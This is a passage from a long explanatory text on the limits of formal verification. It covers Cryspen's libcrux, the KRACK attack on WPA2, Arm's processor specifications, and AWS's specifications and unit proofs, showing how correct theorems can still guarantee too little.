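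Bhargavan wrote that nobody had yet found a bug in the verified code, and that he would be very interested to hear of one. Symbolic Software replied with the two specification errors and the false lemma. None of these affected the Rust program, so they don't contradict his statement if "code" means that program, but the statement was misleading about the state of the proofs. He also wrote that every change to the library must pass verification again before the developers accept it. That fits the findings only if verification includes a check that accepts the slow files without proof.

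That week, Cryspen had started rewriting its documentation to describe its guarantees more precisely and was clarifying its policy on security reports. Its earlier wording had been broad. *libcrux 0.0.3* described most of the library's code as formally verified, and *libcrux 0.0.4* had the tagline "The Formally Verified Cryptography Library", although it also warned that the library was in pre-release. The README in *libcrux* labels each component as mostly unverified, taken from HACL*, or mostly verified with hax. It warns that the Rust functions that give users access to HACL* code may be unverified, and refers readers to more detailed notes on each component.

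Symbolic Software also says that Cryspen blocked its account on the code-hosting site GitHub, rejected its proposed fixes and later adopted them under the chief executive's name. Bhargavan does not discuss these claims in the post, but asks reviewers to work constructively with Cryspen and to be patient while the company investigates.

### Fixes and later findings

Cryspen has fixed many of the errors in running code. VulnCheck's *libcrux before 0.0.6 Cryptographic Implementation Bug Fixes* lists several, including the crash on malformed messages. RustSec's *Incorrect Check of Signer Response Norm During Verification* (2026) confirms that libcrux incorrectly checked the size of numbers in signatures, and gives 0.0.8 as the fixed version. Cryspen made that fix in March and credited Symbolic Software's report. Security advisories cover software that people run, so they don't record whether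 Cryspen has corrected its specifications.

In May 2026 RustSec published a more troubling advisory, *Signature Verification on AVX2 Platforms Mishandles Edge Case* (2026). On many Intel and AMD processors, libcrux could accept an invalid ML-DSA signature if an attacker had also generated the key. RustSec rated the error high severity, and version 0.0.9 fixes it. The advisory does not state whether the faulty function was in the verified part of the library. If it was, the code was wrong where users had reason to expect a proof, which would be more serious than a wrong specification next to correct code.

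Kobeissi also examined hax in another preprint, *Verification Facade* (2026), which presents five small programs that exploit differences between Rust and its translation into F*. In F*, for example, an addition that overflows counts as a crash, but a Rust program compiled for release normally continues with a wrong number. The F* library also leaves some operations undefined. It specifies only that rotating the bits of a 32-bit number gives another 32-bit number, so F* can't distinguish a rotation by 16 places from a rotation by 15. F* fully verified three of the five programs.

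Kobeissi wrote these programs to demonstrate the gaps, so they are not evidence of further bugs in libcrux. His firm accepts in its summary that hax does verify simple code whose loops have fixed limits, which describes much of the arithmetic in ML-KEM. Bhargavan had already listed hax among the tools that users must trust.

Outside research has not settled how reliable libcrux's proofs are. The closest work concerns the messaging service Signal. According to Kobeissi, one of the thirteen vulnerabilities had caused real decryption failures there. Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) prove security properties of Signal's own library in *AlphaProof Code*. Libnanews' *Signal* reports that their proofs replace the low-level cryptographic components with assumptions, so an error in one of them could go undetected.

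## The Wi-Fi handshake that was proved secure and then attacked

Proofs about a security protocol often assume its encryption is secure, as the proofs about Signal's library do. For WPA2, which protects Wi-Fi networks around the world, researchers had proved that both the handshake (an exchange of messages that sets up a key) and the encryption that uses the key were secure. In 2017 Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens of KU Leuven, a Belgian university, published an attack that let outsiders read WPA2 traffic. The attack, which they called KRACK (short for "key reinstallation attack"), contradicted neither proof.

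In *KRACKing WPA2 by Forcing Nonce Reuse*, Vanhoef (2017) recalls that someone at his doctoral defence in July 2016 asked whether WPA2 was really secure. He thought it was, because it had gone 14 years without an attack and researchers had proved it secure.

### Four messages and a counter

When a laptop joins a home network, it already shares a secret with the access point, derived from the Wi-Fi password. The two use this secret to agree on a fresh session key, K:

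1. The access point sends a random number.
2. The laptop picks a random number of its own and computes K from the shared secret and both numbers. It sends its number with an authentication code, a kind of checksum that only someone who knows K can compute.
3. The access point computes the same K and checks the code. It then sends the group key, which protects messages to every device on the network, in encrypted form and with a new authentication code.
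4. The laptop checks this code, installs both keys and sends a confirmation. The access point installs K when the confirmation arrives.

After computing the key K, a device has to install it before encrypting with it. Installing K also sets a counter to 0. The device increases the counter with every packet it sends and encrypts each packet using both K and the counter, so that it never encrypts two packets in the same way.

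### What the 2005 proof established

The handshake comes from IEEE 802.11i, an amendment to the Wi-Fi standard. He, Sundararajan and colleagues (2005), in *A Modular Correctness Proof of IEEE 802.11i and TLS*, analysed it with a logic designed for security protocols. The logic assumes that the attacker controls the network and can read, block or replace any message. In simplified form, they set out to prove two properties:

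*Secrecy: if the laptop and the access point follow the protocol, nobody else learns K.*

*Authentication: if one of them completes the handshake, the other really took part in it.*

KRACK did not break these valuable guarantees. The attack revealed neither K nor the Wi-Fi password, so users did not need to change their passwords. Formal analysis had also improved 802.11i. According to Stanford Security Lab's *Protocol Composition Logic (PCL)*, work with this logic and a complementary model-checking method exposed serious vulnerabilities in the standard, and the standards body adopted the suggested fixes.

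### A key installed twice

Radio messages sometimes get lost, so the access point sends message 3 again if it receives no confirmation. But the laptop may already have received the first copy, installed K and started sending data. Under the standard, it would accept the second copy, install K again and reset the counter to 0. Its next packets would then reuse the counter values of earlier packets.

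This can happen by accident, when noise drowns out the confirmation. An attacker within range can also cause it by blocking the confirmation. The attacker doesn't have to forge message 3, because the access point itself sends it twice.

Repeating a counter value is dangerous because of how WPA2 encrypts. The device computes a string of bits, called the keystream, from K and the counter, and flips a bit of the message wherever the keystream has a 1. Suppose the keystream is 0110. The message 1010 becomes 1100, and a second message, 0011, becomes 0101. The two encrypted messages differ in their first and last bits, and so do the originals. Writing ⊕ for this flipping operation, m₁ and m₂ for the messages and k for the keystream:

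(m₁ ⊕ k) ⊕ (m₂ ⊕ k) = m₁ ⊕ m₂

The keystream cancels out, so an eavesdropper who knows or guesses one message can work out the other without learning K. The message counter in Cryspen's hpke-rs created a similar danger when it returned to 0. With two of WPA2's three encryption methods, a repeated counter value can also let an attacker forge packets.

Some devices failed in a worse way. The cryptographer Matthew Green points out in *Falling through the KRACKs* (2017) that a repeated message 3 made Android 6 install an all-zero key. The software had apparently followed the standard's suggestion to erase the key from memory after installing it, and then installed the erased copy. K stayed secret, but the device was no longer using it.

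### Why the theorem did not rule out the attack

Vanhoef and Piessens stated when they published KRACK that it does "not violate the security properties proven in formal analysis" of the handshake. What users wanted was private data. The theorem about the handshake promised a private key, which is enough only if the device also uses the key properly. The theorem about the encryption had this form:

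*If only the two parties know K, and no counter value repeats under K, outsiders can't read the data.*

The handshake proof showed that the handshake met the first condition, but nobody had proved that it met the second. *Key Reinstallation Attacks* (Vanhoef, 2017) stresses that researchers had proved each part secure but not the combination.

A requirement that would have exposed the problem is easy to write down now:

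*If a device installs K at time t₁ and again at time t₂, then t₁ = t₂.*

The 2005 model had no symbol for installing a key, so He and colleagues could not have expressed this requirement in it. Adding the symbol would not have been enough either. Cremers, Kiesl and Medinger (2020), in *A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2*, identify three simplifications in the model, each of which was enough to hide the original attack:

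- The model did not explicitly represent the properties of the encryption, so repeating a counter value had no consequences.
- It included a sequence number for the group key but none of the other counters. It also assumed that this number always increases, which was false for some devices that followed the standard.
- Each party went through a fixed sequence of steps. The real laptop could go back to an earlier step and process message 3 again.

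In a model with the fixed sequence, the laptop receives message 3 once and installs K once. He and colleagues could therefore have added the missing requirement, proved it, and still missed the attack. They needed both a stronger property and a more realistic model, as with timing channels in seL4.

The summary of the 2005 paper may have made this harder to notice. It describes the proof as valid for a variety of "failure recovery strategies", and resending a lost message is a common way to recover from a failure. A reader could easily have assumed that the proof covered what happens when message 3 arrives twice.

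### Doubts about the proof itself

The attack doesn't contradict the theorem, but it is less certain that He and colleagues had proved it. Cremers (2007), in *On the Protocol Composition Logic PCL*, found several problems with their logic. The basic logic had only one rule for concluding that another party had acted, and this rule worked only for protocols with digital signatures. The WPA2 handshake instead uses authentication codes based on a shared key. He and colleagues had added rules for hash functions, which such codes rely on, but Cremers showed that this extension was unsound, meaning that someone could use it to prove a false statement.

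The proof also appears to have been checked less by computer than the proofs of CompCert and seL4. Slides by John Mitchell, one of the proof's authors, list full formal proofs as a "non-goal" for the decade (Mitchell, 2009). The logic had rules for the steps of a protocol, but no specific rules for the ordinary reasoning that connects those steps. Cremers and colleagues call the 2005 work "proof sketches". The WPA2 case is therefore weaker evidence about machine-checked proofs than the other cases, although it clearly shows how a true theorem can guarantee too little.

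A better proof of the same two properties would not have exposed KRACK. *The Security Proof of a 4-Way Handshake Protocol in IEEE 802.11i* used a different method, the Canetti-Krawczyk model, and also found the handshake secure.

### The first repair and its failure

The obvious repair is for a device to keep its counter unchanged when it receives a message to install a key it is already using. Manufacturers could make this change without altering the messages, so updated devices could still connect to old ones. IEEE, which maintains the standard, added a countermeasure against reinstallation.

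Vanhoef and Piessens (2018), in *Release the Kraken*, found a way around it. A device can receive the group key either in the handshake or when it wakes from a power-saving mode. An attacker could combine the two routes to make a device install a newer group key and then reinstall the older one. Comparing the incoming key with the one in use doesn't prevent this, because the older key differs from the newer one.

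They also found the original weakness in two other Wi-Fi handshakes, and found mistakes in some manufacturers' patches. They concluded that preventing key reinstallation was harder than expected, and suggested that a formal model of the standard would help. They had argued only informally that their own countermeasures worked. IEEE included new countermeasures in its next draft, again without a proof.

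### A model with counters and repeated messages

Cremers and colleagues built a formal model of WPA2 in Tamarin, a tool that takes a description of a protocol and a property and searches for a proof or a counterexample. Their model includes repeated messages, the counters, changes of key and the power-saving mode, and allows any number of devices and connections. It also gives the attacker a new ability:

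*If the attacker has two different messages encrypted with the same key and the same counter value, the attacker learns the key.*

This exaggerates the danger, since repeating a counter value usually reveals messages, not the key. The exaggeration is deliberate because a protocol that withstands the stronger attacker also withstands the weaker one, and any repetition the attacker can exploit now shows up as a failure of secrecy.

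The secrecy property hardly changed. It requires that the attacker never learn a session key that a device has installed, unless the attacker already had the secret from which the key was derived. Cremers and colleagues strengthened the theorem mainly by correcting its assumptions about encryption and message order. Under the rule used for binary search, this repair makes the 2005 mistake a false assumption. If the repair had instead been to add a requirement that a device install each key only once, the mistake would be a specification error.

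Without the patches, the model allows KRACK and its variants. This is a useful form of negative testing, because it shows that the model can detect the failure that prompted it. Cremers and colleagues then added two patches that Vanhoef and Piessens had proposed:

- A device must not reset the counter of a key that is currently installed.
- A device must delete the group key before it enters the power-saving mode.

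With both in place, they proved that the session key and the group key stay secret and that the laptop and the access point authenticate each other. The proof needed about 70 lemmas. Tamarin proved all but three automatically, in about two hours. It spent nearly all of that time on two lemmas stating that devices never reuse a counter value when they encrypt, a part of the problem that the 2005 analysis had left out.

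### What prompted the better model

The improvement began when Vanhoef, while finishing another paper, was looking again at how the OpenBSD operating system implements the handshake. He noticed the function call that installs the key and wondered what would happen if the program made the call twice. The existing proofs gave him no reason to look there, and his answer at the doctoral defence suggests that, if anything, they discouraged it.

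Researchers learned from the attack what to put in the model. The 2020 model has counters, repeated messages and a power-saving mode, and attackers had exploited all of them by 2018. Cremers and colleagues say they did not tailor the model to the known attacks, and the theorem supports them, because it covers every sequence of messages the model allows. They also found no new attacks. But it is much easier to decide which details matter in a standard of more than 3,000 pages after someone has exploited them. Singh, Moreira-Sanchez and colleagues started from known attacks in *Modelling of 802.11 4-Way Handshake Attacks and Analysis of Security Properties*. They used formal methods to check whether each attack broke a required property or showed that the required properties were insufficient.

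The newer theorem doesn't cover part of what Vanhoef and Piessens attacked. If a device reinstalls an old group key, an attacker may be able to replay messages the access point had sent to the whole network. Such a replay doesn't violate secrecy or authentication as the model defines them. Cremers and colleagues didn't find such an attack on the patched protocol or prove that none exists, so they left open whether the second patch achieves its purpose.

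The theorem also covers only the design of WPA2, not the products that implement it. Some Wi-Fi chips had a flaw, called Kr00k, that made them keep encrypting and sending data after a device had disconnected. The standard did not allow this, so the theorem remained true, but owners of those chips still needed a patch.

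## Arm's processor specifications

KRACK worked on devices that followed the Wi-Fi standard. A mistake in a standard, or in a processor manual like those behind CompCert's models, can affect every product built to it and every proof that relies on it. The Xen hypervisor, which runs several operating systems on one machine, once had a security hole because Intel's and AMD's specifications described the same instruction differently. On Intel processors, a program could exploit the hole to gain privileges it should not have had.

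Arm designs processors and licenses its architecture, the description of what every compatible processor must do, to more than 15 other companies. *Defining interfaces between hardware and software* (Reid, 2019) reports that manufacturers made 21.3 billion chips with Arm-compatible processors in 2017. Alastair Reid worked at Arm on turning the architecture description into something a computer could run, and then on checking whether it was right.

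### Running the manual as a program

Arm's manuals define each instruction in pseudocode, which resembles a programming language but was written for human readers. Reid (2016), in *Trustworthy Specifications of ARM v8-A and v8-M System Level Architecture*, describes a five-year project to make the pseudocode executable. He inferred the notation's grammar and meaning from how Arm's manuals used it, corrected the text wherever it broke these rules, and wrote an interpreter. The specification could then load and run programs like a very slow processor.

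The project covered two families of processor, whose manuals together run to more than 6,000 pages and define 1,570 instruction encodings:

| | A-class (phones and tablets) | M-class (microcontrollers) |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of specification | About 40,500 | About 9,900 |
| Supporting lines added to make it run | 3,200 | 4,990 |
| System registers | 586 | 186 |
| Conformance tests | Over 11,000 for 64-bit mode | Over 3,500 |
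| Instructions executed by those tests | Over 2.5 billion | Over 250 million |

Fixing syntax and type errors changed about 12 per cent of the lines. Few of these errors would have confused a human reader, but the work also exposed gaps. In some places a comment stood in for missing code, and no pseudocode described the basic cycle in which a processor fetches an instruction, carries it out and moves to the next one. The manual explained this cycle only in English, in scattered passages.

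Arm already had a large set of programs for testing whether a processor conforms to its architecture, and Reid ran them on the specification. The specification passed every test of individual instructions in both families, and every M-class test of system features such as memory protection. The A-class specification still failed 1 per cent of the memory tests and 2 per cent of the tests that switch between 32-bit and 64-bit programs. These figures exclude tests of debugging and of several processors working together, which made up just under half of all the tests.

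A failed test doesn't show whether the specification or the test is wrong. In one case, the pseudocode and the English text disagreed. The test had originally followed the pseudocode, while Arm's reference simulator followed the English. Someone had noticed the conflict and changed the test to match the simulator. Reid asked the architecture's designers, who said the pseudocode was right. Arm then corrected the English, the simulator and the test.

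Three of the four descriptions had therefore given the same wrong answer. A majority vote like Csmith's would have rejected the only correct one, because the other three were not independent. The simulator followed the English, and the test had been changed to match the simulator.

Other methods found different kinds of error. Random instruction sequences exposed a mistake in an M-class instruction that reports who may access a memory address. Arm also used a model checker to compare five processors under development with the specification. The comparison found no errors in the published text, but it revealed that Reid had misunderstood a rule about instructions whose effect Arm leaves open.

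The most revealing method tracked how information flowed. M-class processors can separate secure from non-secure code. When an interrupt arrives, the processor saves the integer registers and sets them to zero, so the code that handles the interrupt can't read them. To save time, it doesn't do the same for the floating-point registers until that code uses a floating-point instruction. To check whether non-secure code could read secrets left in those registers, Reid changed the interpreter to record which values influenced which others, ran it through every combination of starting and final mode, and searched the records for leaks.

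This kind of analysis found places where the specification did not express what the architects intended. It also found possible attacks that the architects had not considered, so the intended design was itself unsafe. A conformance test could not have shown this, because a test derived from an unsafe design passes when the processor produces the unsafe result.

### Checking the specification against separate properties

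An executable specification describes what a processor does, but it doesn't separately list what must never happen. Suppose the architects add an instruction that reads a protected register and forget to require a check of the program's privileges. The old tests don't use the new instruction, so they still pass. A programmer who follows the specification to build a processor will leave out the check.

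Reid (2017) wrote a second, much shorter description of the M-class architecture, made up of properties that Arm's existing specification should satisfy. *Who guards the guards?* reports that this exposed twelve bugs in the specification, two of them security bugs, although Arm had already tested it extensively. Arm fixed all twelve.

Some of the properties came from English rules in Arm's manual. One rule is about lockup, a state in which the processor stops executing instructions because a fault has occurred that it has no way to handle. The manual lists four ways out: two kinds of reset, entry to debug state, and an exception of higher priority. (An exception is an event, such as a fault or an interrupt, that makes the processor leave its current program and run a handler.) In words, Reid's property is:

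*If a step takes the processor out of lockup, that step includes a reset, an entry to debug state or the start of an exception.*

The requirement about priority is a separate property because it applies to all exceptions. Properties like these describe the behaviour of the whole processor, so one property can catch a mistake in any of hundreds of functions. Reid chose this form partly because it matches how the architects talk about their design, and partly because properties attached to each function would need rewriting whenever somebody reorganised the code.

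To check them, his tool unrolls every loop, replaces every function call with the function's contents, and turns the result into one enormous formula. Z3, the prover that IronFleet and libcrux also used, then searches for a processor state in which a property fails. Some of the properties are invariants, which must hold at all times. The proof has two parts:

1. Every invariant holds after the processor powers on.
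2. If every invariant holds before a step, then every invariant and every other property holds after it.

Together these cover runs of any length, because every run is a power-on followed by a series of steps. The proofs apply only as long as a program avoids instructions whose effect Arm has deliberately left unpredictable.

Reid, in *Formal validation of the Arm v8-M specification*, gives the results for 38 invariants and 23 other properties. Every invariant held after power-on. The results for a single step were less complete:

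| | Security extension off | Security extension on |
|---|---|---|
| Invariants proved | 36 | 33 |
| Other properties proved | 21 | 19 |
| Failed | 1 property | 2 properties |
| Ran out of time | 2 invariants, 1 property | 5 invariants, 2 properties |

The invariants whose proofs timed out weaken the other results, because every proof about a step assumes that all the invariants held before it. If one invariant is false, the proofs that depend on it don't show that their properties hold. Reid therefore presented the method as a way to find bugs and did not claim that it guaranteed the properties.

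### A bug in saving the processor's state

One bug illustrates the whole method. When an M-class processor takes an exception, it saves the interrupted program's state on a stack. The SPSEL field records which of the processor's stacks is in use. The processor must copy this field into bit 2 of the LR register so that the old selection isn't lost.

The architects had already found that the specification sometimes failed to do this. Reid asked them how they could tell that the bug had occurred, but asked them not to describe the bug itself. From their answer he wrote this property, which leaves out steps that include a reset or a return from an exception:

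*If the processor takes an exception, bit 2 of LR afterwards equals SPSEL beforehand.*

Z3 found a state in which it was false:

1. The processor is already running its highest-priority exception handler.
2. Another exception occurs, and the processor tries to save its state on the stack.
3. Saving the state causes a fault of its own.
4. No handler has a high enough priority to deal with this fault, so the processor goes into lockup.
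5. LR does not contain the correct stack selection.

The processor has stopped by then, but the value still matters because an engineer who connects a debugger to find out what went wrong needs to know what the processor was doing before the failure. The architects confirmed that this could be the bug they had found. Reid applied their proposed repair and reran the proofs, and all the properties about taking exceptions held.

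Reid knew the symptom in advance, so this case doesn't show how well the method finds unknown bugs. The twelve bugs are better evidence. They typically involved rare combinations of events, such as one exception causing another or a fault while the processor was returning from a handler. People extending an architecture concentrate on the new feature and easily overlook such cases.

None of the twelve errors had affected actual processors, because Arm's test suites and the English text had led the hardware designers to the correct behavior. The danger was to people outside hardware design who used the formal specification alone, for example to prove that an operating system isolates its programs.

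### The Confidential Compute Architecture

Arm later applied formal methods to a specification written for firmware, the low-level software that comes with a processor. Its Confidential Compute Architecture is for customers who run programs on a cloud provider's computers but don't trust the provider's software. *Sharing is caring* (2026) explains that the customer's virtual machine runs in a protected environment called a realm. Firmware called the Realm Management Monitor stands between the realms and the provider's hypervisor and manages the tables that assign physical memory to each realm.

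Arm specifies each of the firmware's commands by what must be true before and after it runs. A command that gives a realm a page of memory might require that the page is free beforehand and belongs to that realm afterwards. According to slides by Arm's Vafeiadi Bila (2024), the company published the specification as a PDF, and its staff translated it into the language of the proof assistant HOL4. They validated the model and proved an invariant about it. They also checked an implementation in C with the tool CBMC.

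Proving an invariant gives limited assurance about a specification. It shows that no sequence of commands can reach a state the invariant forbids, which is valuable when one wrong table entry could expose a customer's data. But a command that only returned an error would also preserve the invariant, the same gap as in daisy-nfsd's specification. The proof covers the HOL4 version, so it applies to the PDF only if the translation was accurate.

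The check on the C code depends on the specification in another way. *Verifying components of Arm(R) Confidential Computing Architecture with ESBMC* (2024) explains that Arm's engineers automatically generate the code for these checks from a machine-readable version of the conditions. According to the abstract, the researchers added a second tool, ESBMC, because relying on one tool may let bugs go unnoticed. With ESBMC, they reproduced failures that CBMC had reported and Arm's engineers had confirmed. But a second tool can't expose a wrong condition, because both tools work from the same specification.

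### Who checks the properties

Reid's properties are also a specification, so they may be wrong too. Many of them were, at least at first. The manual's rule about entering lockup made several claims, and Reid ran into trouble with most of them:

- It stated that the record of pending and active exceptions does not change. This had been true of the previous version of the architecture, and nobody had updated the text.
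- It stated that the program counter, which holds the address of the current instruction, becomes 0xEFFFFFFE. Z3 found 0xF0000002, which is four higher. For historical reasons a debugger and a program read this register differently, and the rule meant the debugger's view without mentioning it.
- It stated that another field takes an "unknown" value. Since any value at all satisfies this, Reid could not test it.
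- It stated that a certain bit "is not set to 1", which could mean that the bit becomes 0, that it may become 0, or that it stays as it was. The architects told him that it stays as it was.

One property that looked obviously right also failed. Reid expected an exception to interrupt the processor only if it had a higher priority than the current work. Z3 found a counterexample, caused by a fault during the return from a handler, and he changed the property. For the property that still failed with the security extension off, he wrote that he didn't know whether the property or the specification was wrong.

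A further specification to check the properties would raise the same question. Reid instead compared descriptions that were unlikely to share a mistake. He left out many of the manual's English rules because they repeated the pseudocode in much the same structure and would probably have repeated its errors. In slides from the same year, Reid (2017) advises people to test the specifications they depend on, make sure these have several uses, and write "meta-specifications", his name for properties like the ones above.

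This answer works better for some errors than for others. If a property requires something the specification doesn't do, the check fails and somebody investigates. The failures over lockup took time to investigate, but they gave no false assurance, and several led to corrections in the manual. A property that requires too little, like the assertion in Chapar's photo example, passes without warning. Negative testing would help find such properties.

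Reid's way of interpreting unclear rules also made his checks somewhat less independent. He often wrote down several readings, tested which of them the specification satisfied, and asked the architects to confirm the result. If the specification was wrong, this procedure favoured a reading with the same error, and only the architects could catch it. The same group had designed the architecture, so a misunderstanding they all shared could go undetected in every comparison.

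The regress therefore ends with human judgment, not a proof. Reid accepts this and calls checking a formal specification against the architects' informal intent "an unending process". The properties still make that checking much easier, because it is far more realistic to ask experts to agree on 61 short statements than on 15,000 lines of code.

### What Arm had to work with

Few organisations could easily repeat this work. Arm's test equipment dates back to its earliest processors, and Reid cites an estimate that testing takes more than 80 per cent of the engineering effort in a new design. So he could run thousands of existing tests that others had written for another purpose. He could also ask the architects what they had meant, and their answers were final because they defined the product.

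The specification also had many users. Processor designers, test writers and simulator developers each relied on different parts of it and noticed different mistakes. An earlier attempt at Arm to replace the manual with a more formal specification had failed. Reid attributes this largely to its need for support from several groups at once. He repaired the existing text instead and won over one group at a time. When a member of the test team asked which parts of the architecture their tests missed, he added a way to measure this. It showed, for example, that a floating-point test never produced the result −0.0. The test team then supported his project and gave practical help.

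Arm had previously spread its definition of the architecture over the manual, a simulator and the test suite, and disagreements among them exposed errors. Reid wanted the formal specification to become the standard for the others. He recognised that this would make them consistent but remove the redundancy, and could turn the specification into a single point of failure. The separate properties and the wide range of users were meant to reduce that risk.

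Even Arm lacked these resources when it designed something new. While Reid was working on the M-class security extension, there were no official tests for it, because test writers wait for a stable specification. The new architecture was also partly incompatible with the old tests, so he had to build a temporary version of the specification with the old memory protection to run them. He also had to write temporary tests for the security features.

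## Amazon and other companies that write formal specifications

Engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing company, often write formal specifications while a design is still changing, to find its mistakes before they reach users. Arm, by contrast, had to correct the description of processors that its customers were already selling. Nearly everything published about the benefits of AWS's approach comes from its own engineers, who chose which cases to report. However, an outside group re-examined one set of AWS's proofs and found errors in the specifications.

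### Checking designs with TLA+

*Use of Formal Methods at Amazon Web Services* (Newcombe, Rath and colleagues, 2014) describes how AWS engineers had used TLA+, a specification language created by the computer scientist Leslie Lamport, since 2011. An engineer writes down a design in TLA+ and the properties it should have. These may be safety properties, such as never losing saved data, or liveness properties, such as eventually answering every request. The engineer also lists what the design relies on and what can go wrong around it, including lost messages, crashes and mistakes by human operators. A model checker called TLC then checks the properties against every possible order of these events.

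Checking a design with TLC differs from the proofs about CompCert and seL4 in two ways. TLC can finish only if the modelled system is small, with a few servers and a few requests, so it could miss a bug that appears only in a larger system. It also checks a design of a few hundred lines, not the program that runs.

By 2014, seven AWS teams had applied TLA+ to ten large systems. The paper lists results for some of the more complex ones:

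| Component | Lines of specification | Result |
|---|---|---|
| S3 (file storage), network algorithm | 804 | 2 bugs, and more in proposed optimisations |
| S3, moving data in the background | 645 | 1 bug, and another in the first proposed fix |
| DynamoDB (database), copying data between servers | 939 | 3 bugs |
| EBS (virtual disks), volume management | 102 | 3 bugs |
| Lock manager, shared data structure | 223 | More confidence, but a liveness bug escaped |
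| Lock manager, copying data between servers | 318 | 1 bug, and confirmation that an optimisation was safe |

Tim Rath, who designed the way DynamoDB copies data and survives failures, had already tested the production code on a simulated network that lost, duplicated and reordered messages. He had also written informal proofs, which exposed several bugs in early versions. He then learned TLA+ and wrote a specification in a couple of weeks. TLC, running on ten machines, found that a sequence of failures and recoveries could lose data. The shortest such sequence had 35 steps, and design reviews, code reviews and testing had all missed the bug. Newcombe and colleagues argue that such a sequence is likely enough to matter, because AWS handles millions of requests per second and its engineers have seen combinations of events at least as complicated.

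Specifications also helped engineers judge fixes. Bogdan Munteanu modelled an algorithm with a known bug that had surfaced only after months of testing. TLC found the bug in seconds. His team had already designed and reviewed a fix, but when he added it to the model, TLC showed that the problem could still occur in another way. In another case, two engineers independently specified the same algorithm in quite different styles and both found the same critical bug, so the result evidently didn't depend on how one person wrote the model.

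*How Amazon Web Services Uses Formal Methods*, a shorter version published in 2015, repeats the paper's claim that engineers at every level learned TLA+ and got useful results in two to three weeks. It also explains how they persuaded colleagues to try TLA+. They called their presentation "Debugging Designs" and at first avoided the words "formal", "verification" and "proof", because many programmers considered such methods impractical.

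### What the designs left out

The lock manager bug is an example of a missing requirement. TLC did not catch the design's liveness violation because the engineers had not set TLC to check liveness.

Newcombe and colleagues also describe failures that they did not know how to specify usefully. Suppose a server slows down for a moment. Its clients stop waiting and resend their requests, which adds to the load and slows the server further. Every request may still get an answer eventually, so the liveness property holds, but for customers the service is down. An engineer could specify a maximum response time, but AWS's disks, networks and operating systems do not guarantee one, so no realistic design could meet it.

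Engineers most often asked how they could know that the code matched the verified design. The 2015 article answers, "we do not know". It argues that the design still has to be right first, because a coding mistake is extremely unlikely to cancel out a design mistake.

Intel also had trouble with an assumption. Lamport's web page *Industrial Use of TLA+* includes a report from the company on a processor design that its engineers had checked before writing the detailed hardware description. In the areas they checked, only one bug in the processor's internal design reached a finished chip. According to the report, the bug arose because the team had accepted an unfounded claim that the affected logic would never interact with certain protocols. A model checker explores only the interactions in the model, so it could not have tested that claim.

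### AWS's account in 2025

*Systems Correctness Practices at AWS*, a 2025 update by Brooker and Desai, gives a less optimistic account of training than the earlier paper, which Brooker also worked on. As TLA+ spread beyond the first teams, many engineers struggled to become productive with it because it looks more like mathematics than a programming language. The first users may have been unusually motivated, since some had taught themselves in their spare time.

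AWS has therefore developed another language, P, since 2019. In P, a developer describes a system as a set of machines that change state and send each other messages, which is how most Amazon programmers already think about their services. The S3 team used P when it changed the service so that a customer who writes a file and then reads it always gets the new version. According to Brooker and Desai, P exposed several design bugs early in that project.

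Amazon also reports gains in speed. By modelling how the Aurora database commits a transaction across machines, engineers found a way to cut the number of network round trips from two to one and a half. In another project, a team used a proof assistant to confirm that a faster version of the RSA encryption code was correct. The optimisations increased throughput by up to 94 per cent on one of Amazon's processors. Without such proofs, a team might have considered these optimisations too risky.

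The overload problem from 2014 remains largely unsolved. Engineers now call such breakdowns metastable failures, because the system stays broken after the original cause is gone. Brooker and Desai rank them among the most important causes of cloud outages and say these failures don't fit neatly into the categories of safety or liveness. AWS increasingly studies them by simulating how a system behaves under load, but the tools are still immature.

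### Wrong specifications for a C library

AWS's own specifications for aws-c-common, a library that provides basic data structures to many other AWS programs, contained errors. AWS had checked the library with CBMC, the tool Arm later used on its firmware. CBMC works directly on C code and covers all inputs up to a chosen size. For each function, AWS's engineers wrote a "unit proof", a short C program that states what may be assumed before the function runs, calls the function, and states what must be true afterwards. Because the specifications are written in C, ordinary developers can read and maintain them.

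For *Verifying Verified Code* (2021), Priya, Zhou and colleagues spent a year moving all 169 unit proofs to a second tool, SeaHorn, and most of them to a third. AWS had relied on code review and coverage reports, which list the lines a check reaches, for confidence in the specifications, but Priya and colleagues still found six errors.

The most important error was in the definition of a valid byte buffer, a stretch of memory for storing data. A buffer has three parts: the address of the memory, the capacity (how many bytes it can hold) and the length (how many it holds now). In outline, the definition was:

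```
valid(buffer) :=
    (capacity = 0 and length = 0 and address = NULL)
  or
    (capacity > 0 and length <= capacity
     and the program may write to the first `length` bytes at address)
```

The last line should have `capacity` where it has `length`. A buffer with capacity 10, length 0 and address NULL has no memory, but it counts as valid because the last line only requires that the program can write to its first zero bytes, which is trivially true. A function that appended three bytes to this buffer would pass a capacity check and then write to memory that doesn't exist.

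The unit proofs used this definition both as an assumption before the call and as a requirement after it. An assumption that is too weak is usually safe, because the function must then handle impossible buffers too, and the proof fails if it can't. AWS's proofs still passed because other parts of their set-up always gave the buffer real memory. The weak requirement was more dangerous, since a function could have returned a ten-byte buffer with no memory and still passed. The library's unit tests also used the definition, but they could not reveal the mistake because every correct buffer satisfies it.

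The definition had been wrong for at least two years. Priya and colleagues first modelled memory allocation as always successful, and SeaHorn flagged some of the requirements as unreachable. When they allowed allocation to fail, one of the unit proofs failed, and the counterexample led them to the error in the definition. In response, AWS reviewed all its CBMC proofs and fixed numerous related problems.

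The six errors came to light in several different ways:

| Error | How the researchers found it |
|---|---|
| The buffer definition tested length, not capacity | They let memory allocation fail |
| A comparison treated an empty string and an empty buffer as different | They let memory allocation fail |
| A multiplication check tested for overflow in addition | They removed a limit on the inputs |
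| "And" in place of "or" made a condition impossible | SeaHorn reported assertions that could never run |
| A check for ordinary C strings was applied to AWS's own string type | A programming editor displayed a warning |
| A stand-in for a deletion function did not reduce the number of entries | They replaced it with the real function |

The multiplication error shows how a shortcut can hide a wrong specification. The function multiplies two 64-bit numbers, a and b, and reports an error if the result is too large. Let M be the largest 64-bit number, 2⁶⁴ − 1. Whenever the function reported an error, the unit proof required b > 0 and a > M − b, which means a + b is too large, when it should have required that a × b be too large.

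To save time, the engineers had restricted a to 0 or M. If a is 0, the product never overflows. If a is M and the product overflows, b is at least 2, so the sum overflows too. The wrong requirement was therefore true in every case CBMC checked. It fails when a = b = 2³², because the product is 2⁶⁴, which is too large, but the sum is 2³³. SeaHorn was fast enough to check all inputs and produced a counterexample.

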